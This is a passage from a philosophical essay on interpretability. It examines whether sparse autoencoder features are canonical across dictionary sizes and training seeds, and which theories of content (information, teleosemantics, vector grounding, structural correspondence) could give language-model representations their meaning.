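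Grindrod therefore also looked at 25 features chosen at random from SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They included features for air conditioning systems, roofing materials, pilot credentials and the keyword "namespace" in computer code. These topics are recognisable but too specific to be the basic ingredients of other meanings. Larger dictionaries are unlikely to help. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features, far more than there are words in the vocabulary, so those SAEs did not have to find a small set of shared parts. Training for sparsity can also make general features split, or leave gaps that specific features cover. Grindrod also sampled features from Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to make some features more general. That sample included features for the verb "to be" and mathematical notation, but still no clear set of basic meanings.

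Fodor and Lepore described the underlying difficulty long before SAEs existed. A theory that explains concepts by their primitive features does not explain how those features relate to one another, so the more primitives it has, the less it explains. At the extreme, every concept has its own primitive, and the theory is reduced to statements such as "dog" means dog.

### Gaps between features

Grindrod concludes that features are not more basic than words and that holists can add them to the network. A feature for salt would be a node alongside the word "salt", and both would get their meaning from their neighbours. This extension is natural because Templeton and colleagues found that features with related meanings tend to lie close together, as words do.

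However, a feature is a direction, and between any two directions there is a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. The direction halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to the first. Halving the angle again gives 0.92, then 0.98, and this can continue forever. Grindrod worries that this would give infinitely many features, which a network of nodes could not represent, so he requires the features to be countable.

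An account based on nearest neighbours needs gaps between features, and countability doesn't guarantee them. The fractions are countable, but there is another fraction between any two of them. If every direction were a feature, no feature would have a nearest neighbour, because there would always be a closer one. An SAE's dictionary has gaps because it is finite, but those gaps depend on how many features the researchers chose to train. For the network of relations to belong to the model, the gaps must come from something other than that choice.

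Grindrod replies that meaning is discrete even though the space is continuous. On his view, we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning systems, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose features lie close together in Claude 3 Sonnet. He allows exceptions such as "tall", since the height at which someone counts as tall varies continuously with context.

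The reply is plausible for salt and air conditioning but less convincing for Keller and Goodall. Researchers often estimate the vector of a general concept by averaging its members, so the point between two famous women might be close to a concept that covers both. The argument also rests on intuitions about meaning, and some evidence from models points the other way. Temperatures, years and colours form continuous shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. The smooth steering between days is weak evidence on its own, but Mistral 7B's representation of "very early on Monday" also lay towards Sunday, so points between the days corresponded to times people can describe. In ordinary text, however, the same model's representations of weekdays gathered at seven separate points. Meaning in language models may therefore be discrete for some subjects and continuous for others. Grindrod's "partially" discrete space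 requires no more than this, but a network with gaps would then cover only some concepts.

A holist could create the gaps by sorting the points into categories. Gärdenfors and Holmqvist, in *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces*, compared four sorting rules in experiments on how people form concepts. Some assign a new item to the category with the closest typical member, another to the category of the closest known example. These rules can disagree. For example, if someone has called 0 and 10 degrees "cold" and 14 and 16 degrees "mild", then 11 degrees is closer to the average mild temperature, 15, than to the average cold one, 5, but the closest known example is 10 degrees, which is cold. The network's nodes would then depend on the rule used, much as Churchland's similarities depended on the dimensions.

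Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids this problem because it compares activations for particular inputs, which does not require counting concepts. If holists used sentences as the nodes, "Today it's 70 degrees" and "Today it's 71 degrees" could lie close together without anyone deciding whether they express one concept or two. The distances would be well defined even for continuous subjects such as temperature. But the network would relate uses of words, and holists would still need a way to group those uses into concepts.

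## The view that no set of features is privileged

Because researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, its features are an awkward basis for holism and for any attempt to read off the concepts a model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Sceptics about feature dictionaries argue that SAEs do not find such a set, and some doubt that one exists. They note that the features change when researchers alter only the size of the dictionary or the random numbers from which its training starts.

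### How features change as a dictionary grows

A small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one may have separate features for full stops, commas and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. This is called splitting. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into three features in a larger dictionary.

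In absorption, a broad feature remains but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower feature has taken them over. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A feature that picks out female names except Lily doesn't match any concept people use, and someone who relied on it to find female names would miss every occurrence of "Lily".

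Both effects come from the pressure towards sparsity. Suppose that "female" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "Lily" adds (0, 1), so the activation for "Lily" is (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Strengths on "Sue", (1, 0) | Strengths on "Lily", (1, 1) | Penalty on "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "female" (1, 0), "Lily" (0, 1) | female 1 | female 1, Lily 1 | 2λ |
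| "female" (1, 0), "Lily" (0.71, 0.71) | female 1 | Lily 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Training favours the lower penalty. The "Lily" direction in the second row already includes "female", so the "female" feature must be zero for "Lily" or the SAE would add that part twice. An encoder can easily do this by setting the strength of "female" to the first entry of the activation minus the second, which is 1 for "Sue" and 0 for "Lily". If every female name had its own feature, the SAE would never need the general "female" feature, and this would be splitting rather than absorption.

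The "rock and paper" feature in the triangle example was an example of composition, in which an SAE merges separate concepts into one feature. This can happen even when the concepts vary independently. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features represents each coloured shape with two of them, such as "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can use just one, such as "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles share a colour. At the extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every activation in its training data would be as sparse as possible but would explain nothing.

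### Missing features and divisible ones

These changes would matter less if small and large dictionaries described the same concepts at different resolutions. Leask and colleagues tested this on SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if a feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if it duplicated information already there, because the SAE then added that information twice.

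Many features did supply something new. The dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where that feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

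Large dictionaries have the opposite fault, because many of their features can be broken into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It had 2,304 features and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

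It is less clear that the parts are more basic concepts. The feature for the Android operating system divided into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, but Californian cities are only associated with Android and are not part of what "Android" means. The meta-SAE also explained only about 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists may lie in the remainder, as in Fodor's residuum problem. Researchers also chose the meta-SAE's size, and a different size could give different parts. The experiment is good evidence that the features in the large dictionary are not atomic, but it gives no reason to regard the smaller dictionary as fundamental. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

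### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues are more optimistic. They regard splitting, absorption and composition as side effects of a short-sighted training objective, which a better one can reduce. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Apart from a minor term that keeps features in use, its loss is

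L = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖²

where ĥ₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and ĥₙ the one from the largest. Their main experiment used five dictionaries, with 2,048 features in the smallest and 65,536 in the largest.

In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "female" but not for "Lily". It still has to reconstruct (1, 1) as closely as it can. The squared error is 1 if "female" is active and 2 if it is inactive, so the feature has to stay active on "Lily". Once a larger dictionary adds a feature for "Lily", the best direction for it is the missing part, (0, 1).

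Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, looking at features for the first letter of a word, such as one for words that begin with E. It had an absorption rate of 0.05 and needed one feature for each letter, while an ordinary SAE of the same kind had a rate of 0.49 and needed about three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variation in the activations, 70 percent compared with 72 percent for the ordinary SAE, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

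This removes some distortions but does not give a canonical set of features. To measure absorption, the researchers had to train a probe for each letter and treat its output as the correct answer, so they decided in advance that "begins with E" should have its own feature. They also chose the sizes of the five dictionaries, which affect how general a concept must be to appear in the smallest one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting the dictionaries does not guarantee that different training runs will produce the same features.

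### Training the same SAE twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. Even the order of the data was the same. Because two runs list their features in different orders, the researchers paired each feature in one run with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize total similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that partner in both.

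In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 15 features five times and used a similar one-to-one rule for it. The dictionary sorted a reasoning model's sentences by the kind of step each performed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (June 2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature whose decoder direction was within about 45 degrees of its own (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The feature's reappearance rate is the fraction of those runs with a match, so a feature matched in 76 of the 95 has a rate of 0.8.

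| Study | Model | Features per dictionary | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% of features shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% of features shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,000 | Mean reappearance rate about 0.75 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93% of features matched |

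The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the models and matching rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which makes a match easier, but requiring one-to-one pairs hardly changed their results. Dictionary size probably explains much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they enlarged the dictionary for a single model. The 93 percent match therefore does not contradict the 30 percent. Fifteen features for whole sentences can capture only the broadest differences, which every run finds. Agreement on a few broad categories does not settle whether there is one correct list of finer ones.

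Features that don't reappear in other runs can still make sense. One of Paulo and Belrose's runs had a feature for abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in another run, with an alignment of only 0.10, responded to characters in the middle of longer words. Across nine runs, about 35 percent of the features in a given dictionary appeared in no other. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

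Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 52 percent of features had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and they call these features stable. About 10 percent, which they call unstable, had a match in at most 5 percent of the other runs. With longer training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8 percent.

Unstable features were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "wr". Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "so as to", reflexive pronouns or words about peace and calm. The word "substring" occurred in 39 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88 percent accuracy.

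A match in direction is also weaker than it sounds. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied image models, where two features can point the same way but respond to different parts of a picture. Let c be the cosine similarity of two features' directions, ρ the similarity of their strengths across all inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what they add to the activations, relative to the size of what the original feature adds, is

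1 + r² − 2rcρ

If two features have the same direction and overall strength (c = 1 and r = 1) but ρ is 0.5, the result is 1, meaning the mismatch is as large as the feature's own contribution. Li removed a feature from the model, separately removed its match from another run, and compared how each removal changed the model's output. The changes were nearly the same for 12 to 70 percent of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The figures may differ for language models, but matching features by direction alone could overstate agreement there too.

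### Why subspaces recur when single features do not

Two SAE training runs can learn entirely different features that cover the same region of activation space. Suppose the activations in that region fill a plane. One SAE covers it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane from at most two of its features. The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature in either has a match in the other, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

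Gerasimov and colleagues built a test of this kind with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run. The features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself much more consistently. Features that tile a curved manifold could vary between runs for a similar reason.

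The evidence from GPT-2 fits this explanation but is less clear. The unstable features spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they occupied in one run also accounted for most of the unstable features in others. But that subspace took up roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, so two runs would overlap a good deal by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise the directions of unstable features in one run, which did almost as well in another. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

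If the explanation is right, the sceptic is correct about the features but not about everything the SAE finds. A recurring plane is a property of the model's activations and does not depend on the seed, but it is a poor candidate for a concept unless something else determines how to divide it.

### Labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good label is independent evidence that a feature is real. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers, then trained SAEs on these models that had learned nothing. After the features were labelled, a language model read texts with some tokens marked and judged from a feature's label whether those were the tokens that had activated it.

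In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the labels scored well for random networks because such a network still starts from the same vector whenever "lion" occurs. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "lion", and "the word lion" is an accurate label for it.

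The features of trained and random models did differ, but the scores did not reflect this. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if the model were building more abstract representations. In random models, they mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a high score for a label is weak evidence that the model has learned the labelled concept, because the pattern may come straight from the vocabulary. It does not show that features from trained models are artefacts.

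Checking which features recur when SAEs are trained repeatedly is a better test than scoring the features' labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high label scores, but the share that recurred across training runs fell sharply.

### When two representations count as the same

The comparisons between runs assume that two directions are the same feature if the angle between them is small. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, from September 2026, argues that any claim about "the same representation" depends on which changes we treat as a mere change of description. Those changes form what mathematicians call a group, because we can combine any two of them and undo any one. A larger group leaves fewer properties intact:

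| Changes that count as redescription | Distances | Angles | Lines and subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating, reflecting and shifting | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The same, plus uniform rescaling | Changed | Kept | Kept |
| The same, plus stretching along some axes | Changed | Changed | Kept |

Take two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so they are at right angles. If we double the first entry of every activation, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine similarity is

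(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 3/5 = 0.6

A probe with weights (1, 1) gave 2 for the original direction (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). If we halve the probe's first weight to compensate for the stretch, it gives ½ × 2 + 1 = 2 for (2, 1) and ½ × 2 − 1 = 0 for (2, −1). As in the example of gender and French, the readings stay the same even though the angle changes. If we had tripled the first entry instead, the cosine similarity would have been 0.8, and two originally perpendicular features would have counted as one under a threshold of 0.7.

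This matters if the model can compensate for such a stretch without changing its behaviour, as it can in the part of an attention head that compares tokens. The head computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and uses the dot product q·k to set how strongly the first token attends to the second. Doubling the first entry of every key and halving the first entry of every query leaves all the dot products unchanged. More generally, any invertible linear change to the keys leaves them unchanged if the queries undergo the matching change. Two copies of a model can therefore compute the same function while the angles between their keys differ. One memory-saving method discards keys with high cosine similarity to others, so it could discard the keys of different tokens in the two copies.

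Many models restrict this freedom by using rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. If each pair rotates at its own speed, the model can keep the dot products unchanged only when a pair is rotated or rescaled as a whole. For example, it can compensate for doubling both entries of a pair, but not for doubling just one. Each pair can still be rescaled by a different factor, so the angles between keys are not fixed.

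None of these changes affects the residual stream, where researchers train many SAEs. At least in models that rescale activations only by their overall length, rotating the whole stream would not change the output if all the layers' weights compensated, but a rotation preserves angles. Stretching one axis would change angles, but it would also change the length by which the model rescales, and the weights could not in general compensate for that. The argument is therefore a strong objection to comparing keys by angle but a much weaker one to comparing SAE features from the residual stream.

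One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in it are facts about the actual model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this but replies that the angles are properties of those weights, not of the function they compute. To claim more, a researcher would have to show that the angles stay the same when the model itself is retrained. Retraining an SAE on one fixed model, as in the experiments above, does not test this.

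### Rival concepts and rival translations

Even with fixed coordinates, different concepts can explain the same activations. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give an example with two possible activations, u and v, each occurring half the time.

- On a noisy account, concept a is present three quarters of the time and concept b the rest. Concept a produces u two times in three and v otherwise, while b always produces v.
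- On an exact account, concepts c and d are each present half the time. Concept c always produces u, and d always produces v.

The noisy account also predicts that u occurs half the time, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½. But on the noisy account, v is equally likely to come from a or b, while on the exact account, it certainly comes from d. We cannot decide between the accounts, however many more activations we collect. Squires and Ravikumar show that the concepts can be unique, apart from simple changes such as relabelling, only if we add assumptions about how concepts produce activations. An SAE's design includes such assumptions, for example that few concepts are present at once.

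Quine had reached a similar conclusion about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present whenever the other is. The linguist could point to two parts of one rabbit and ask whether they are the same gavagai, but this would help only if the linguist already knew the word for "same", and the word they took for it might mean "belongs to the same animal as". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and yet conflict with each other. He called this the indeterminacy of translation and held that there would be no fact about which manual was right.

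Choosing features resembles translating a language in that one choice can compensate for another. A linguist who changes the translation of "gavagai" can keep all the predictions by also changing the translation of "same", and a researcher who stretches an axis can keep all the readings by also changing the probe. In both cases, the evidence tests the scheme only as a whole.

But the comparison supports the sceptic less than it seems to. Quine's translation manuals fit the evidence equally well, but SAE dictionaries differ in how accurately they reconstruct activations and in how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstructions replace the originals. Quine's manuals also conflict with each other, while a dictionary with a "punctuation" feature and one with a "comma" feature can both be right, like maps at different scales. The stretched axes don't conflict either, because they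 express the same facts with different numbers.

The noisy and exact accounts come closer to a real conflict, but further experiments might settle it. If researchers could bring about concept a directly, they could see whether it sometimes produced v. Quine thought that no physical fact, including facts about the speakers' brains, would settle a translation, which is a much stronger claim than that we lack evidence. The results on SAEs show that activations alone don't determine which dictionary is right, but leave open whether something else could.

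### What the stable features do

Realists, who think that models have features of their own for SAEs to find, can accept that dictionaries contain artefacts and still deny that all dictionaries are equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues' strongest evidence for this comes from removing sets of stable features and sets of unstable ones. The unstable sets were four times as large, because unstable features are active less often. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the model's next-token predictions, while removing the smaller stable sets did much more damage to both.

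They also pooled the features of many runs, dropped near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief training, these dictionaries explained almost as much of the variation in the activations as an ordinary SAE, and their features had slightly better labels. Dictionaries built from the least reproducible features did much worse. So for this model and layer, about half of an ordinary dictionary recurs with almost any seed, and that half accounts for most of the variation the dictionary explains. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that features are only patterns imposed by the method.

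However, agreement between seeds cannot rule out a mistake that every run makes. Absorption comes from the training objective, which was the same in all 96 runs, so a feature for female names except Lily could be perfectly stable. Agreement also depends on the type of SAE. With about the same number of features active at once, SAEs that use the penalty λ‖z‖₁ had 81 percent stable features and almost no unstable ones, but they explained 83 percent of the variation instead of 89 percent. Some of the less stable directions are useful too. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their pooled dictionary further, some of its features drifted towards directions that reappeared less often.

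SAEs trained on less data can also match a reference SAE on several measures of quality without reproducing its features (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). To count as one of the model's own concepts, a stable feature should also survive a change in the size and type of the dictionary. Some features may pass that test, but the "make sure" feature disappears from a smaller dictionary, and the Einstein feature splits into parts.

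## What could give an internal state its meaning

Even if every SAE found the same feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers would not yet know what the feature was about. It could represent the bridge itself, text about the bridge, or the likelihood that the word "Gate" comes next. A representation's content is what it is about, and philosophers have several theories of what gives a physical state one content rather than another.

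People in machine learning often use "representation" without taking a position on what gives an internal state its meaning. As Landau and Keren explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), engineers apply the word to any internal encoding that a model can use. This causes problems only when someone draws conclusions about what the encoding stands for. Their example is the hypothesis that large models are converging on one representation of reality, which rests on measurements of how similar the arrangement of activations is across models. Such measurements compare models only with one another, so they cannot establish what any activation stands for.

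### Information, use and error

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this theory poses no special obstacle to language models representing the world, since probes regularly find information about the world in their activations. But every effect carries information about its cause, so the theory makes every effect a representation, even one that nothing ever uses. The theory also has trouble with mistakes. A representation must be capable of being wrong, but in the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense of "information", a state carries the information that a dog is present only if a dog is present.

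Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore sets three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

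Harding applies them to an invented case. BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb, and trains a probe to tell nouns from verbs.

The probe's error on new words gives a minimum for how much information the activations carry:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

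Here Z is the word's class, H(Z) is the uncertainty about it before the activation h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe then predicts word class from the activations with an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

To test whether the model uses this information, the experimenter changes an activation so that the probe's prediction of whether the word is a noun or a verb becomes less certain, while probes for other properties, such as tense, give the same answers. The model's output should then get worse in the expected way. Harding illustrates this last condition with grammatical number. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If it relies on the information that the subject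 is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50 percent each. A switch to "was" would also make the output worse, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model had used the subject's number. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use an activation, so Harding wants the result to hold for many plausible probes, not just one.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter moves the activation for "waltzes" until the probes classify it as a noun, again without changing other properties. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word. If the activations had carried no information about word class, they could not have misrepresented it, because they would not have represented it at all.

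*Representation in large language models* drops the third criterion and objects that the second ties representation too closely to a single task, making it less useful for explaining what a model does on other tasks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds a separate test for misrepresentation redundant for beliefs. Even if the test is unnecessary, a theory of content still has to explain what makes a representation incorrect.

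Harding's criteria also leave some questions about individuation open. Two properties may be so closely correlated that experimenters cannot change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding allows that it may then be indeterminate which one the activations represent. The researcher must also choose a task and a property before applying the criteria. "Noun" and "verb" are properties of text, so BERT could meet all three criteria without representing anything about John or waltzes.

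### Causes, functions and history

Jerry Fodor showed how hard it is to explain error in terms of causes alone. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person who takes a horse for a dog has made no mistake. This disjunction problem also arises for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its weak responses to other bridges count as errors only if something other than its causes makes it represent the Golden Gate Bridge alone.

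The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that an internal state's meaning depends on its function. A heart that stops has failed because hearts are for pumping blood, and what they are for depends on why evolution kept them. In the same way, a state that is for indicating dogs has failed if it occurs in response to a horse. The main advantage of such theories, called teleosemantic, is that they explain error without an outside interpreter who decides what the state should have meant.

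History can also distinguish between properties that nearly always occur together. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past. Frogs kept this habit because those things were usually food, not because they were black. On Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, the frog therefore makes a mistake when it catches something small, black and inedible. Shea also allows a habit to get its function without evolution, if it persists because it helps an individual survive or because the individual learns from feedback.

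The best-known objection to teleosemantics uses a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a living person. This Swampman walks, talks and seems to recognise friends, but it has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. On the classical teleosemantic view, its internal states have no function and therefore no content, so what seem to be its thoughts about dogs are not about anything. Many people find this hard to accept, because Swampman has the same internal organisation as the person. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they would gain some as it interacted with its surroundings and learned from feedback.

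Language models have no evolutionary history, so if only evolution can supply the functions that content depends on, nothing in a model has content, however well the model performs. Landau and Keren suggest, on the basis of Shea's theory, that learning is enough, in which case training can supply those functions.

This has an awkward consequence for interpretability. Suppose a random number generator produced a file identical to the weights of a trained model. Every probe, SAE and steering experiment would give the same results on both, but only the trained model's states would have content. To establish content, researchers would therefore need to know how the weights arose, as well as the weights and activations themselves. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs from this chance duplicate because its weights result from training. A more welcome consequence of the theory is that the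 "lion" features SAEs find in networks with random weights represent nothing, because no training gave them a function.

### The vector grounding problem

Training might supply the wrong kind of history, because models learn from text. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry leads only to more symbols, none of them connected to the world. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same difficulty for systems that compute with vectors.

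"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five meanings of "grounding" in the literature. A representation of dogs might be connected to actual dogs, to sights and movements, to other words such as "pet", to what other speakers mean by "dog", or to a store of facts about dogs. Only the first, called referential grounding, connects the representation to the world. The other four connect it to other representations, which need grounding themselves.

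For the same reason, they think adding images or a body does not automatically solve the problem. They imagine a network that learns to predict what comes next from millions of recordings, each containing everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. Its representation of a football would have rich links to sights, sounds and kicks. But like a language model, the network would have learned only from records of other people's contact with the world.

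Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something in the world and some process of selection has preserved it because it carries that information. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly, since people who deal with the world write their training text. Most people likewise know of enriched uranium only through others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises the difficulty that people often write about things that are absent, fictional or false, so the word "coconut" is a poor indicator that a coconut is nearby.

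The second condition is harder to meet. Training on plain text rewards the model for predicting the next token, which is a fact about text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. The answer "Warsaw" would still be right for a model whose task is to predict what people write, but wrong for one whose task is to answer truthfully.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most chatbots go through a further stage of training in which people rate their answers, partly for truthfulness. Success in this stage depends on how the world is, so the internal states that contribute to that success can acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

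There are at least three objections to this answer:

- Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they had missed the news from Poland, they would have rewarded "Warsaw" as well. A defender can reply that raters' beliefs usually depend on the facts, so their ratings do too.
- *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* argues that this training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were. In a 2026 restatement, Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that useful states persist through the further training because of the information they carry. A state could meet that requirement without changing at all.
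- A function of the whole model does not settle the content of each part. Williams notes that a model could give true answers by relying on the statistics of words, or predict text by first working out the facts.

The third objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to know what a particular feature represents. Researchers would have to show that training preserved the feature because it carried information about the bridge, and no one has yet shown this for any feature.

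The 2026 restatement also suggests, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games. The Othello network fits this well, since its internal record of the board helps it predict legal moves, which is plausibly why training produced the record. But the location of Poland's capital is not determined by any amount of text, unlike an Othello position, which follows completely from the rules and the list of moves.

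The published article, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding would achieve if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière say, it does not imply understanding. Grounding would at least help interpretability by making a feature's label true or false regardless of how people read the model's output.

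### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. On structural theories of content, internal states can represent things in the same way. This requires pairing the states with things outside the system so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Williams cites place cells in a rat's brain, which are active when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, and several models of navigation use these connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

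The best argument for this view is that it explains why an accurate internal map leads to success and an inaccurate one to failure. The view also seems to suit systems trained on text, because text preserves much of the world's structure. For example, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT and two similar models tend to have more similar activations for the names of more similar colours. The match was modest but closer than chance would explain.

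The main objection is that correspondences are far too easy to find. Three feature strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 match the order of cold, warm and hot, but also that of village, town and city. Defenders therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. Williams, following Shea, divides this into two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing must depend on the relations among the internal states. If the slight differences in colour among a person's neurons happened to match something outside, they would fail this condition, because nothing in the brain responds to them.
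- **Relevance to success:** the system must do better at its task when the match with the outside structure is closer. A frog's neural activity might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog to catch anything.

A language model's internal states can always correspond to the statistics of words as well as to things in the world. The representations of "red" and "orange" may lie close together only because people use the two words in similar contexts. The model would then exploit the match with word statistics, and the match with colours would be a by-product. Similarly, the pattern of day names in text may be enough to explain why the representations of weekdays form a circle.

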